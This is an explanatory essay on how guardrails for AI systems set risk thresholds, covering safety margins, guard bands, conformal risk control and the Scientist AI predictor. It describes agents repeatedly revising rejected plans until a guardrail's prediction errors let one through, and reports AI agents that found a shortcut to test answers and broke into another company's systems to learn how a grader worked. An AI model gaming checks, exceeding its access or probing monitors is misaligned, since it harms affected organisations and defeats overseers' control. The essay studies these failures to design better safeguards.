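# Safety margins, imprecise probabilities and smoothed decision rules around risk thresholds

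## How a risk threshold turns a small error into a different decision

A risk threshold turns an estimated probability of harm into a decision. An action goes ahead if the estimate is below a chosen level and stops if it is above. Physicians use such thresholds to decide whether to treat a patient, and banks use them to decide whether to approve a card payment. Designers of AI systems now propose them as a check on what a system may do or answer. The rule is easy to state and audit, but two actions with almost equal estimated risks receive opposite decisions if the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Every estimate has some error, so near the threshold the error alone can change the decision.

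Designers can respond by putting the threshold below the level that matters, working with a set of probabilities instead of one, or assuming the worst of the plausible hypotheses. They can also send doubtful cases to a reviewer, make the rule depend on earlier estimates or decisions, or let the chance of approval fall gradually as the risk rises. All of these lose some useful actions, and whether the loss is worthwhile depends on where the threshold came from and how much damage a wrong decision near it does.

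### Where the cutoff comes from

The rule requires a predictor, a model that assigns a probability to a statement such as "this action will cause harm". In the designs most relevant here, the predictor is meant to output a posterior, the probability obtained by updating a prior (the probabilities held before seeing any data) on the data with Bayes' rule. A guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm with a cutoff, c. It withholds the action if the probability exceeds c and releases it otherwise.

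Suppose that a harmless action brings a benefit B, that a harmful one causes a loss L, and that withholding brings nothing either way. If the probability of harm is p, releasing the action is worth on average

(1 − p)B − pL = B − p(B + L).

This value falls in a straight line as p rises, and it reaches zero at

c = B/(B + L).

Releasing an action is better than withholding it only when its probability of harm, p, is below the cutoff c. In the running example, releasing a harmless action is worth 1 and releasing a harmful one is worth −99, so a release is worth 1 − 100p on average and c is 1%. An action that is 98% likely to be harmless is therefore withheld, because releasing it would lose 1 on average.

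The formula is old. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the cutoff from a table of four costs, one for each pairing of a decision with the truth. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives it as the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. If harm is what we want to detect, a false alarm forfeits B and a miss incurs L, so the cutoff is again B/(B + L). *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) had already derived similar thresholds for medicine. It gives the probability of disease at which a physician should start testing instead of withholding treatment, and the higher probability at which the physician should treat without testing.

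Elkan also pointed out how easy it is to measure different opportunity costs against different baselines by mistake. In his example, a published table of loan costs, rejecting a customer who would have repaid costs the bank 1, the forgone profit, while rejecting one who would have defaulted costs nothing. The two entries should be equal, because the bank has the same cash after either rejection. He advised measuring every outcome from one fixed baseline, the state of affairs before the decision, which is what the value of 0 for withholding does here. If a designer in the running example instead scored a harmless release at +1 and a withheld harmless action at −1, they would count the same benefit twice, and the cutoff would be 2/101, or 1.98%, almost twice its proper value.

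That zero is an assumption. If withholding causes an average loss W, because a patient goes without advice or a security hole stays open, the break-even point rises to (B + W)/(B + L). With W = 1, it doubles to 2%.

The derivation also assumes that p is correct. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) states that comparing a posterior with a cutoff computed from costs gives the best decisions only if the classifier is calibrated for those costs. A calibrated classifier's probabilities match observed frequencies, so about one in a hundred of the actions it predicts at 1% should turn out harmful. A predictor can rank actions perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. Elkan gave the example of naive Bayesian classifiers, a simple and widely used type, which tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities far too close to 0 or 1.

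A designer with such a predictor can correct its probabilities or move the cutoff. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes a method for choosing the cutoff that tries each probability the classifier produced on its training data, adds up the resulting misclassification costs on a separate validation set, and keeps the cutoff with the lowest total. Either repair takes a lot of data when harms are rare. Distinguishing a true harm rate of 1.0% from one of 1.2% takes roughly 10,000 observed outcomes of actions predicted near 1%, because even with that many, the observed rate has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. The running example therefore uses an error bound δ of 0.2 percentage points, which is the largest gap assumed between the predicted probability and the one it should equal.

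### The Scientist AI guardrail

The most developed AI proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, a design led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Montréal nonprofit LawZero. Its central component is a predictor that learns to approximate posterior probabilities for statements in ordinary language, and whose training never rewards it for the effects of its answers on the world. An earlier paper from the project, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposed using this predictor as a guardrail for other AI systems. The guardrail estimates the risk of a proposed action or answer and rejects it if the estimate is above a threshold. It may also need a second cutoff, because a conditional probability is undefined when its premise has probability zero. The guardrail can therefore reject any question whose premise has a probability below some small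 number.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gave the guardrail an exact rule. The designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system having reduced people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. When the system is about to release an answer, the predictor estimates the probability of H twice, once supposing that it does and once supposing that it abstains. The guardrail converts both estimates to log-odds, subtracts the second from the first, and counts a negative result as zero. If the result is α or more, the system withholds the answer.

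The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor at any starting probability. An increase of α = 0.4 multiplies the odds by about 1.49, so the guardrail blocks any answer that would raise the odds of harm by roughly half or more.

Suppose the predictor puts the probability of harm at 0.100% if the system abstains. An answer that would bring it to 0.149% raises the log-odds by 0.399 and is released. An answer that would bring it to 0.150% raises them by 0.406 and is withheld. The cutoff is at about 0.1491%. The two answers differ by one thousandth of a percentage point, or one extra case of harm in 100,000. Bengio and colleagues' definition withholds an answer at exactly α, but a later remark describes answers up to and including α as released. This discrepancy makes no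 practical difference, since the decision changes abruptly at the cutoff under either reading.

The rule uses a ratio of odds, so the same α permits very different amounts of added harm depending on how much harm there was to begin with.

| Probability of harm if the system abstains | Line for release at α = 0.4 | Added harm at the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0149% | 0.005 points |
| 0.1% | 0.149% | 0.049 points |
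| 1% | 1.485% | 0.485 points |
| 10% | 14.2% | 4.2 points |

With the stakes of the running example, a benefit of 1 offsets an increase of about one percentage point in the probability of harm. The guardrail is far stricter than that in the upper rows of the table and far looser in the last row. So α does not behave like a break-even cutoff, and the rule cannot be used to compute one because it has no term for the answer's usefulness.

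The logarithmic scale also changes what counts as a small error. When the harm probability is near 0.1%, an error of 0.2 percentage points is twice the probability itself. If the predictor inflates both odds by the same factor, the factor cancels in the subtraction. An error that adds the same amount to both probabilities does not cancel, and it can lead to a release even though it overstates the harm. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.10% under abstention and 0.16% under release, a log-odds rise of 0.471, so the guardrail should block the answer. If the predictor overstates both by 0.2 percentage points, it reports 0.30% and 0.36%, a rise of only 0.183, and the guardrail releases the answer.

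The predictor will always have some error. Exact Bayesian inference over so many statements is intractable, so training can only bring the predictor closer to the posterior with more computation, and Bengio and colleagues leave the size of the remaining gap to future work. Their accuracy claim covers most questions rather than every one, so after any finite amount of training the predictor may still be overconfident on rare questions. The posterior can also be wrong about the world if the data are limited or the prior is poor.

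The paper argues that with enough computation the predictor will be right about statements of the form "the posterior probability is below b", except in what it calls the knife-edge case, where the posterior equals b. If the bound is 1% and the posterior is 0.9%, an error smaller than 0.1 percentage points cannot put the prediction on the wrong side, but if the posterior is exactly 1%, any error, however small, can. The general name for this property is knife-edge sensitivity, meaning that at the cutoff an arbitrarily small change in the prediction reverses the decision. A posterior rarely equals the bound exactly, but a real predictor has the same problem whenever the posterior is within the predictor's error of the bound, which in the running example means anywhere from 0.8% to 1.2%. The paper's remedy is a conservative margin sized to that error.

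The paper's main theorem does not cover wrong decisions caused by ordinary error near the threshold. It bounds the chance that training yields a predictor whose mistakes are coordinated across many questions to bring about H. Ordinary errors near the threshold are honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and the paper excludes harms from those. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, includes the same caveat about one-off honest mistakes.

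### Why some jump has to remain

No deterministic rule with two outcomes, however well designed, can treat nearly equal risks in nearly the same way unless it ignores the risk altogether. Suppose the decision, coded as 1 for release and 0 for withhold, depends continuously on p. A continuous function on an interval that takes the values 0 and 1 must also take every value in between, including one half, which is not an available decision. The only continuous rules are therefore the constant ones, which release everything or withhold everything.

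Repeated halving shows the same thing without appealing to continuity. If a rule releases at 0% and withholds at 100%, its decision at 50% must differ from its decision at one of those ends. The half of the interval between 50% and that end therefore has opposite decisions at its two ends, and it can be halved in the same way. After twenty halvings, the two ends are less than one ten-thousandth of a percentage point apart and still receive opposite decisions. The argument doesn't depend on the value of c, the quality of the predictor, or the number of lines in the rule.

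*Buridan's Principle* (1984), by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, gives an older, physical version of this argument. It starts from a donkey in medieval philosophy that stands between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. If the donkey's later position depends continuously on where it started, then for any deadline, some range of starting positions leaves it still between the bales. Lamport concluded that a discrete decision based on a continuous input "cannot be made within a bounded length of time". A continuous mechanism must therefore give up either the discreteness or the deadline. He applied this to a driver who must either cross a railway track before a train arrives or wait for it to pass, and to circuits that must decide within one clock tick whether a signal has arrived. Such circuits can get stuck at a voltage that some components read as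 0 and others as 1.

A guardrail in software does not get stuck in this way. It compares stored numbers with a finite number of binary digits, and Lamport exempted computation on values that are already discrete. The program always reaches an answer in time, but its decision does not vary continuously with the input. In practice, an "arbitrarily small" change means a change in the last stored digit.

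Lamport considered the usual proposals for avoiding this problem, and several of them reappear in the design of guardrails. The most common is to add an option for cases in which the mechanism cannot decide, such as having the driver stop if unsure whether it is safe to cross. Lamport replied that the driver must then decide whether he can decide. Similarly, a guardrail with a review option has one threshold between release and review and another between review and withholding, and a tiny change at either threshold still switches the outcome. The option can still be worth having, because a switch from release to review may take only a few minutes of somebody's time, whereas a switch from release to withholding loses the action altogether.

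Recent AI designs use more than two outcomes. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an architecture in which an action may proceed, go to further verification or to a person for approval, or be replaced by a safer fallback. In one example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to repair the vulnerability, to interrupt an essential service and to open another weakness, and the system compares these estimates with thresholds set in advance. Each added threshold is another point at which a small error can change the decision, so a proposal that is clearly acceptable on two of the estimates may still be borderline on the third.

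The jump disappears completely only if the outcomes themselves form a continuum. In Lamport's example, someone who can't choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream can take half of each. An AI agent could similarly be given a graded permission, such as a spending limit or a rate of access that shrinks as the predicted risk grows. But many actions, such as sending an email, can't be divided this way.

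Randomization handles indivisible actions differently, by making the chance of release a continuous function of p. Two nearly equal risks then get nearly equal chances of release, although each draw still ends in a release or a refusal. Lamport argued that random vibration cannot guarantee a decision by a deadline, but this objection does not apply to a randomized guardrail, which always decides.

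The remaining option is to accept a jump and manage it. A designer can move the jump by setting the cutoff below the level that must not be exceeded. The distance between the two is the safety margin. The designer can also use hysteresis, which means the rule blocks at one level and releases only at a lower one. Thermostats do this to avoid switching on and off every few seconds. The decision still jumps, but small fluctuations in the prediction around one value no longer switch it back and forth.

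### When a flipped decision costs little

A jump must exist, but it is not necessarily harmful. Elkan observed that when the two decisions have equal expected costs, either is optimal, so either can be chosen without loss for a prediction exactly at a true break-even cutoff.

How fast the loss grows away from the line follows from the value of a release. In the running example that value is 1 − 100p, which is the same as 100(c − p). If the true probability is above c and the guardrail releases the action anyway, the expected loss is 100(p − c). If it is below c and the guardrail withholds, the forgone value is 100(c − p). The expected value lost by a decision, compared with the best decision for the true probability, is its regret, and for a wrong decision it equals

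100 × |p − c|, or in general (B + L) × |p − c|.

A prediction that is off by at most δ can produce a wrong decision only when p lies within δ of the cutoff. The regret is therefore at most (B + L)δ. In the running example, this is 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, a fifth of the value of a harmless action.

Suppose an action has a true harm probability of 1.1%, but the predictor puts it at 0.95%. The guardrail releases it, whereas an exact predictor would have led to the opposite decision. Out of a thousand such releases, we would expect 989 to be harmless, gaining 989 in total, and 11 to be harmful, losing 1,089. The expected net loss is 100, or 0.1 per release. A single release could still lose 99, but so could releasing an action with a true harm probability of 0.99%, which an exact predictor would let through. About 10 in a thousand of those releases would be expected to cause harm.

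The total damage also depends on how many proposals fall near the threshold. If proposals are spread fairly evenly around it, the share whose decision flips is their density at the threshold times the size of the shift. Suppose true harm probabilities run evenly from 0% to 10%, so that each percentage point holds a tenth of the proposals, and the predictor understates every one by 0.2 points. Then 2% of all proposals go out when they should not. Their regrets run from 0 to 0.2 and average 0.1, so the loss per proposal is 0.002. A perfect predictor would yield a gain of 0.05 per proposal from the same stream, so the error reduces the gain by 4%.

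This loss grows with the square of the error, because a larger error flips more decisions and makes the worst of them more harmful. Halving δ therefore cuts the loss to a quarter. If the designer's cutoff is the true break-even point, spending money on a better predictor does more good than elaborate treatment of borderline cases, at least until the predictor stops improving.

### When a flipped decision is serious

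All of this assumes that the cutoff is the point where gains and losses balance, which isn't true of many cutoffs. A regulator might license a system on the condition that no released action carry more than a 1% chance of harm, or a company might promise the same to its customers. A release at 1.1% breaches that hard limit whether the expected loss is 0.1 or zero. A break-even point and a hard limit can both be 1%, but if a harmless action became worth 2 instead of 1, the break-even point would rise to 2/101, close to 2%, while the hard limit would stay at 1%.

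By this test the thresholds in Scientist AI are hard limits, because the guardrail's rule doesn't depend on how useful an answer is. Bengio and colleagues use two thresholds. The first, α, applies to each release, and the second, A_safe, caps the extra log-odds of harm from all releases over the whole deployment. The designers set A_safe by judging what is acceptable, and it is the limit that must not be exceeded. A slight overshoot of α does not by itself breach it. For the harms the paper has in mind, a single wrong release may contribute very little. In its example of a mental-health chatbot, severe harm to many healthy users comes only after the guardrail wrongly accepts long series of replies, and the paper illustrates the scale with 100 safety-critical replies to each of 100 users. But if an action does its damage at once, such as deleting a database, one wrong release is enough to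 cause all of the harm.

The paper also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and that nothing happens when the system abstains. Where abstaining carries a risk, the paper calls for a separate analysis of the threshold. With a hard limit on both sides, an error in either direction would breach a limit, and lowering the cutoff would only replace one kind of breach with the other.

A flip also does more damage when someone has misjudged the losses. Suppose a harmful action actually loses 999, not 99. The true break-even point is then 0.1%, and a release at 1% loses 9 on average. An error that moves an action from just above the 1% line to just below it now loses 9, forty-five times the earlier bound of 0.2, and every correctly predicted action between 0.1% and 1% is also released at an average loss. If a harmful action loses only 9, the 1% cutoff is too strict, and each blocked action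 near it forfeits about 0.9. When L is much larger than B, the cutoff is close to B/L, so a tenfold mistake about the loss moves it about tenfold. Estimates of how bad a rare harm would be can easily be wrong by that much. An error of 0.2 points in the probability is minor in comparison, so handling the probability with great care gains little if the losses behind the cutoff are a guess.

Losses also differ from one action to the next. Elkan's example was a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount. Refusing a payment gains the bank 20 dollars if the payment was fraudulent and loses it 20 dollars if not. With these figures, the bank should refuse a 100-dollar payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15.5%, and a 10,000-dollar payment once it passes about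 2.1%. A single cutoff would be wrong for nearly all payments. The possible losses vary at least as widely for a guardrail on an AI agent that both drafts emails and changes server settings.

Finally, proposals may not be spread evenly. If an agent revises a rejected plan until it passes, accepted plans will tend to cluster just below the threshold. Lu and Bengio's architecture allows the system to request a revised plan, which is sensible but can cause this clustering. Suppose that 40% of proposals have a predicted harm between 0.8% and 1%. If a routine retraining raised the predictions by 0.2 points, all of these proposals would be blocked, whereas with an even spread only 2% of proposals would have flipped. If the original predictions were instead 0.2 points too low, the true probabilities would lie between 1% and 1.2%, and the loss would be 0.04 per proposal, twenty times the loss with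 an even spread. Under a hard limit, 40% of proposals would be breaches.

When an agent revises a plan many times, the versions that pass will also include a disproportionate number whose risk the predictor understated, so the predictor's average error is worse on released actions than overall. No one has yet measured how strongly AI agents would cluster their plans just below a probability cutoff, but they do adapt to checks when they can. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers of a security test and identified a risk that an automated grader would notice. By Lu and Bengio's account, they attacked mainly to learn how that grader worked. Adapting to a guardrail would be easier for an agent that already knew its threshold.

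## Setting the cutoff below the real limit

If no released action may carry more than a 1% chance of harm and the predictor makes errors, a designer can have the guardrail refuse any action whose predicted chance of harm is above 0.8%. Engineers and measurement laboratories have long set their working limits below the real ones in this way. The rule is easy to state and prove, but choosing the margin is harder because the proof assumes that the size of the predictor's error is already known.

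### What a margin guarantees

Write q for the predicted probability of harm, p for the probability it should equal, and m for the safety margin. The guardrail releases an action only if

q ≤ c − m.

Suppose the predictor is never off by more than δ, so that p is at most q + δ. A released action then satisfies

p ≤ q + δ ≤ c − m + δ.

When m is at least δ, the right-hand side is at most c, so no released action exceeds the limit. No smaller margin guarantees this. In the running example, a margin of 0.1 percentage points would put the cutoff at 0.9%, and the guardrail could release an action with a true harm probability of 1.1% if the prediction were exactly 0.9%.

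With the full margin of 0.2 points, the applied cutoff is 0.8%. The guardrail always releases an action with a true harm probability of 0.6% or less, because its prediction cannot be above 0.8%. It never releases an action above 1%. Between 0.6% and 1%, the outcome depends on the prediction error. The guardrail may refuse an action at 0.7% because the predictor put it at 0.85%, and release one at 0.95% because the predictor put it at 0.78%. Both actions are within the 1% limit, so the refusal was unnecessary.

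Without a margin, the predictor's error can cause either a needless refusal or a breach when the true risk is between 0.8% and 1.2%. The margin shifts this range to between 0.6% and 1% without narrowing it, and every mistake in it is now a needless refusal. The decision still changes abruptly, since predictions of 0.7999% and 0.8001% lead to opposite decisions, but neither can breach the limit.

That is a clear gain if 1% is a hard limit, but if it is only the break-even point, the margin can make things worse. Refusing an action whose risk is just above 0.6% causes a regret of almost 0.4, twice the largest regret that the same error could cause without a margin. A designer who has a calibrated predictor and wants only the best average result has no reason to add a margin.

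The proof needs δ only to bound how far the predictor can understate harm. Overstatement rules out some useful actions but never causes a breach. A designer can therefore set the margin to the largest possible understatement, which may be much smaller than the largest possible error if the predictor tends to overstate harm.

The margin must also be smaller than the limit. If the limit were 0.1% and the predictor could be off by 0.2 percentage points, the cutoff would be below zero and the guardrail would release nothing. The Scientist AI guardrail can have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues say its trigger α is "chosen conservatively to account for estimation error", and the rule subtracts one estimated log-odds from another. If each estimate can be off by 0.1, the difference can be off by 0.2. Designers who want no answer to raise the log-odds of harm by more than 0.4 must then set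 α to 0.2, which allows an estimated rise in the odds of about 22% instead of 49%. If each estimate can be off by 0.2, α must be zero, and the guardrail withholds everything because it blocks any answer with a rise of zero or more. When the harm probability is near 0.1%, a log-odds error of 0.2 is only about 0.02 percentage points, a tenth of the error bound in the running example.

### A margin around the posterior

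The Scientist AI paper has its own version of the margin rule, Claim 4.18, which covers intervals. Someone wants to know whether the posterior lies between a lower bound l and an upper bound h. If the predictor is within δ of the posterior, then

l + δ < q < h − δ implies l < posterior < h.

The paper allows a small probability β that the predictor's error exceeds δ, so the conclusion holds with probability above 1 − β. Only the upper end matters for a cap on harm, and h = 1% again gives a cutoff of 0.8%.

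The lower end matters when someone needs to show that a probability falls inside a band, which the rule allows only if the band is wider than 2δ. With δ at 0.2 points, no prediction can establish that a posterior lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. A prediction can show that an action is clearly below or clearly above the limit, but not that it is borderline.

The paper's definition of epistemic caution also includes a margin. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ, or makes the mirror-image mistake near 100%. If ρ is 1%, a failure near zero means predicting less than 0.5% when the posterior is above 1%. A guardrail that releases actions only when the prediction is below 0.5% would therefore breach a 1% limit on the posterior only where the predictor fails in this way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of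 such failures among deployment questions shrinks to zero as training continues. Their result depends on the assumption that gaps of any fixed size between prediction and posterior become ever rarer, since a failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2.

The paper compares the rare questions on which the predictor may still be overconfident to experiments in conditions in which an established scientific theory had never been tested. It suggests using wide enough confidence intervals where safety is at stake, but gives no values for β or δ, which a designer needs to set this kind of margin.

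Claim 4.18 also covers only the distance between the prediction and the posterior. Suppose an agent proposes a new kind of software patch, and the data contain few examples of such patches failing. The posterior probability of an outage is 0.7% and the predictor estimates 0.75%, but 2% of these patches cause an outage. The guardrail releases the patch even though the claim holds. More computation would only bring the prediction closer to 0.7%. Better data or a better prior could move the posterior, but until then the designer needs a second allowance for how wrong the posterior may be. That allowance has to come from comparing predictions with what happened afterwards, because training cannot supply it.

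### When an agent can choose among many candidates

A bound that holds with probability 99.9% sounds safe, and for a single proposal picked without regard to its prediction it is. Now suppose that an agent produces 1,000 candidates and that the predictor's errors on them are independent. With β = 0.1%, the chance that the predictor misses by more than δ on at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

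One such miss need not do any damage, since the predictor may have overstated the harm, or understated the harm of an action far below the limit. But an agent that keeps submitting plans until one is accepted selects for misses that let through actions above the limit. Suppose it writes 1,000 versions of a plan, each with a true harm probability of 1.5%, and submits them one after another until the guardrail accepts one. The guardrail refuses any version whose predicted risk is within 0.2 points of the truth. The only version that can get through is one whose risk the predictor has badly understated, even though the bound may hold for the other 999.

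The designer could demand a smaller β. The chance of at least one miss among N candidates is at most Nβ, whether or not the errors are independent, so keeping the total at 0.1% for 1,000 candidates takes a β of one in a million. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the margin would grow only from 0.2 to about 0.3 points and the applied cutoff would fall to 0.7%, because a miss rate of 0.1% corresponds to 3.29 standard deviations and one in a million to 4.89. That estimate deserves little trust, because checking an error rate of one in a million takes millions of cases with known answers, and a predictor may make far larger errors on strange inputs than a normal distribution implies. Limiting the number of attempts is more dependable. With ten attempts instead of 1,000, and the original margin, the chance of a miss drops to about 1%.

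The 63% could be too high for a real agent, because rewordings of one plan probably share most of their errors, and a thousand of them may amount to only a few dozen independent tries. It could also be too low, because an agent that learns from each refusal searches better than chance. Bengio and colleagues state their convergence assumption for the questions that the running system selects, so in principle it covers the results of such a search. But a β measured on ordinary proposals may not hold for proposals that an agent has searched for.

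Even without any search, a margin for each release doesn't limit the total. The paper warns that many acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, and suggests dividing the system-wide budget A_safe among them once somebody has worked out how the changes in log-odds combine. Suppose the changes add, the budget is 0.4, and the system will make 100 releases. Each release may then raise the log-odds by 0.004. To leave any room under that limit, each log-odds estimate has to be accurate to better than 0.002, which at a harm probability of 0.1% means about 0.0002 percentage points. A predictor of rare harms is very unlikely to be that accurate, so a guarantee for a long deployment would need something besides a margin on each release.

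### Guard bands in measurement

Laboratories that test products against a specification have a similar difficulty, because when an item's measured value is close to the limit, its true value may be on the other side. The standard treatment is in JCGM (2012), a guide to measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. The specification sets a tolerance limit for the true value. The laboratory accepts an item only if its measured value is within a stricter acceptance limit, and the gap between the two limits is the guard band. ILAC, a global association of laboratory accreditation bodies, describes the guard band as "basically a safety factor" in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019).

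Without a guard band, an item measured exactly at the tolerance limit has about a 50% chance of violating it. Guard bands are commonly two standard uncertainties wide, where the standard uncertainty u is the standard deviation of the measurement error. If uncertainty about the true value follows a normal distribution around the measured value, an item measured at the acceptance limit then has a 2.3% chance of being out of tolerance, and items further inside have a smaller chance. The table shows the chances for different guard band widths, using a harm limit of 1% and u = 0.1 percentage points.

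| Chance that an action at the applied cutoff breaches the 1% limit | Margin, in standard uncertainties | Applied cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.00% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.87% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.84% |
| 2.3% | 2.00 | 0.80% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.77% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.69% |

The left column gives the chance that an action's harm probability is above 1%, which is different from the chance that the action causes harm. Here u is the standard error of a harm rate estimated from 10,000 outcomes, so the error bound of 0.2 points in the running example is two standard uncertainties. With that bound, a cutoff of 0.8% leaves up to a 2.3% chance of a breach. The proof above ruled out a breach only because it assumed that the error could never exceed 0.2 points.

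JCGM distinguishes this risk, which concerns one item with a known measurement, from the share of all items that are both accepted and out of tolerance. That share depends on what the factory produces as well as on the instrument. If the factory rarely makes items near the limit, the laboratory will rarely accept a bad one. In the earlier example, proposals were spread evenly, with a tenth of them in each percentage point of harm probability. With u = 0.1 points and a cutoff of 0.8%, roughly 1 proposal in 12,000 would go out with a harm probability above 1%. If an agent's revisions moved 40% of all predictions into the range from 0.6% to 0.8%, the figure would be about 1 in 590, even if the errors stayed the same size.

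The guide illustrates the drawback with a factory that makes precision resistors, 10% of which are outside the specification. The factory tests them with a quick ohmmeter and uses a guard band a quarter of the common width. Of 100 resistors, it accepts 84, of which one is faulty, and rejects 16, of which seven are good. Inspection therefore cuts the share of shipped resistors that are faulty from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good. JCGM notes that for a given process and instrument, moving the acceptance limit generally cannot reduce both kinds of error at once.

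A guard band can also put the cutoff above the limit. Police, for example, want to be sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. In the guide's calculation, for a limit of 100 km/h and a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%, they need a reading of about 107 km/h to be 99.9% confident. A guardrail would likewise need a cutoff above the nominal limit if its refusals did more damage than its releases.

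ILAC points out that the same item can pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one, so it expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measurement. The same advice applies to AI companies, because a company that chose its margin after seeing a model's predictions could choose one that the model would pass. The guidelines also explain that when each laboratory uses its own uncertainty, a less precise laboratory needs a wider band and accepts fewer items, so the result depends on who did the test. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by setting one guard band for all laboratories, based on the largest uncertainty it permits. AI developers with predictors of different quality would have the same problem, and would also be tempted to understate their uncertainty.

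The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory can check its ohmmeter against a better one, but no instrument can measure the harm probability of a single action. A developer sees only whether the action was harmful, and has to infer the predictor's error from the frequency of harm in large groups of actions. If the predictor is accurate on average across a group but understates the risk of one kind of action within it, the developer will not see that error in the group average.

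### Safety factors and the case for probabilities

Structural engineers usually divide the limit by a safety factor, whereas metrologists subtract a margin from it. With a safety factor of 2, a beam must be able to carry twice the largest load its designers expect. In the running example, dividing the 1% limit by 1.25 gives a cutoff of 0.8%, the same as subtracting 0.2 percentage points. But if the limit were 0.1%, dividing by 1.25 would give a cutoff of 0.08%, while subtracting 0.2 points would give a negative cutoff, which no probability could meet. Division is right when the predictor's error grows in proportion to the probability, and subtraction is right when the error is about the same size at every probability.

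Many engineers have moved from safety factors to probabilistic design, in which they estimate how load and strength vary and calculate the probability of failure. The usual complaint about safety factors is that the same factor can provide very different amounts of safety. Suppose a component has an average strength of 150 and must bear an average load of 100, a safety factor of 1.5. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 10, the load exceeds the strength about once in 5,000 cases. With standard deviations of 20, the factor is still 1.5, but the load exceeds the strength in nearly 4% of cases, almost 200 times as often.

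In *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (2011), the philosophers of technology Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson concluded that probabilistic design should complement safety factors rather than completely replace them. Calculated failure probabilities are useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but in most applications it would be wrong to treat them as the objective chance of failure. Safety factors also give some protection against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, such as a failure mechanism the designers had not thought of.

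The distinction fits the two kinds of error that a guardrail has to allow for. With enough test cases, a developer can estimate how far the predictor is from the posterior and calculate a guard band for it. The gap between the posterior and the world includes mechanisms of harm that are missing from the data, so there may be nothing to calculate from, but a designer could cover it with a factor chosen by judgement. A factor of 2 would require the posterior to be below 0.5%, and subtracting 0.2 points for the predictor's error would give an applied cutoff of 0.3%. Because the predictor can also overstate harm by 0.2 points, the guardrail would be certain to allow an action only if its posterior were 0.1% or less. With a factor of 3, the applied cutoff would be about 0.13%, and the guardrail would not be certain to allow any action.

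### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control takes a different approach, because it requires no value for δ or u at all. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues set out the method in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It chooses the cutoff from past cases with known outcomes. For a guardrail, the developer collects n proposals, records the predicted harm of each, and finds out whether it is in fact harmful. For any cutoff t, let k(t) be the number of harmful proposals with predictions below t, which are the ones the guardrail would have wrongly released. If r is the target rate of harmful releases, the developer uses the largest t for which

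(k(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r.

(For graded losses between 0 and some maximum, the total loss replaces k(t) and the maximum replaces the 1.) The chance that the next proposal is both released and harmful is then at most r.

The added 1 counts the next proposal as a harmful release, whether or not it turns out to be one. Suppose the developer already knew that proposal's outcome and could choose the highest cutoff that kept harmful releases to at most a share r of all n + 1 cases. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new case is no more likely than any other to be a harmful release, so its chance of being one is at most r. The actual cutoff is never higher than this imagined one, and lowering a cutoff never adds harmful releases, so the chance is also at most r under the actual rule.

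With a target of 1% and 1,000 labelled cases, k(t) + 1 can be at most 10.01, so the developer may allow up to nine harmful releases among them. The developer needs at least 99 cases to use the formula. With 98, even a cutoff that would have released nothing harmful gives 1/99, which is more than 1%, so the developer has to withhold everything.

The guarantee holds for any predictor, even one with a wrong posterior or overconfident probabilities, because the labels come from the actions' actual outcomes. A poor predictor leads to a stricter cutoff and fewer useful releases.

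The method bounds the share of all proposals that are both released and harmful, not the harm rate among released proposals. If a guardrail releases 1,000 of 10,000 proposals and 100 of those cause harm, the share is 1%, but the harm rate among releases is 10%. In the earlier example, where harm probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 10%, a developer with a perfect predictor and a 1% target would set the cutoff at about 4.5%, far above the 1% limit on each action. To get a 1% cutoff, the developer would need a target of 0.05% and at least 1,999 labelled cases. If fewer than 1% of all proposals were harmful, a 1% target could allow the release of every proposal, including an action that was almost certain to cause harm.

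The guarantee also holds only on average across the possible sets of labelled cases. With 1,000 cases and nine permitted harmful releases, about 46% of sets would give a cutoff whose long-run rate of harmful releases was above 1%, assuming that no two predictions tie and that the sets contain enough harmful cases. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a particular cutoff keeps the rate at or below 1% can permit only four harmful releases.

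Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet. It fails if users start asking for different things, if the developer updates the agent, or if the agent learns which proposals get through. The search described above also breaks it, because a proposal that an agent chose from 1,000 candidates for its low prediction does not resemble the labelled cases. A developer could restore the condition by labelling proposals that went through the same search, and labelling new ones whenever the agent changes. The developer also needs to know whether the withheld proposals would have been harmful. A reviewer can often judge this for a text, but may have to guess the label for an action with slow or indirect effects.

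### Margins in AI rules and company frameworks

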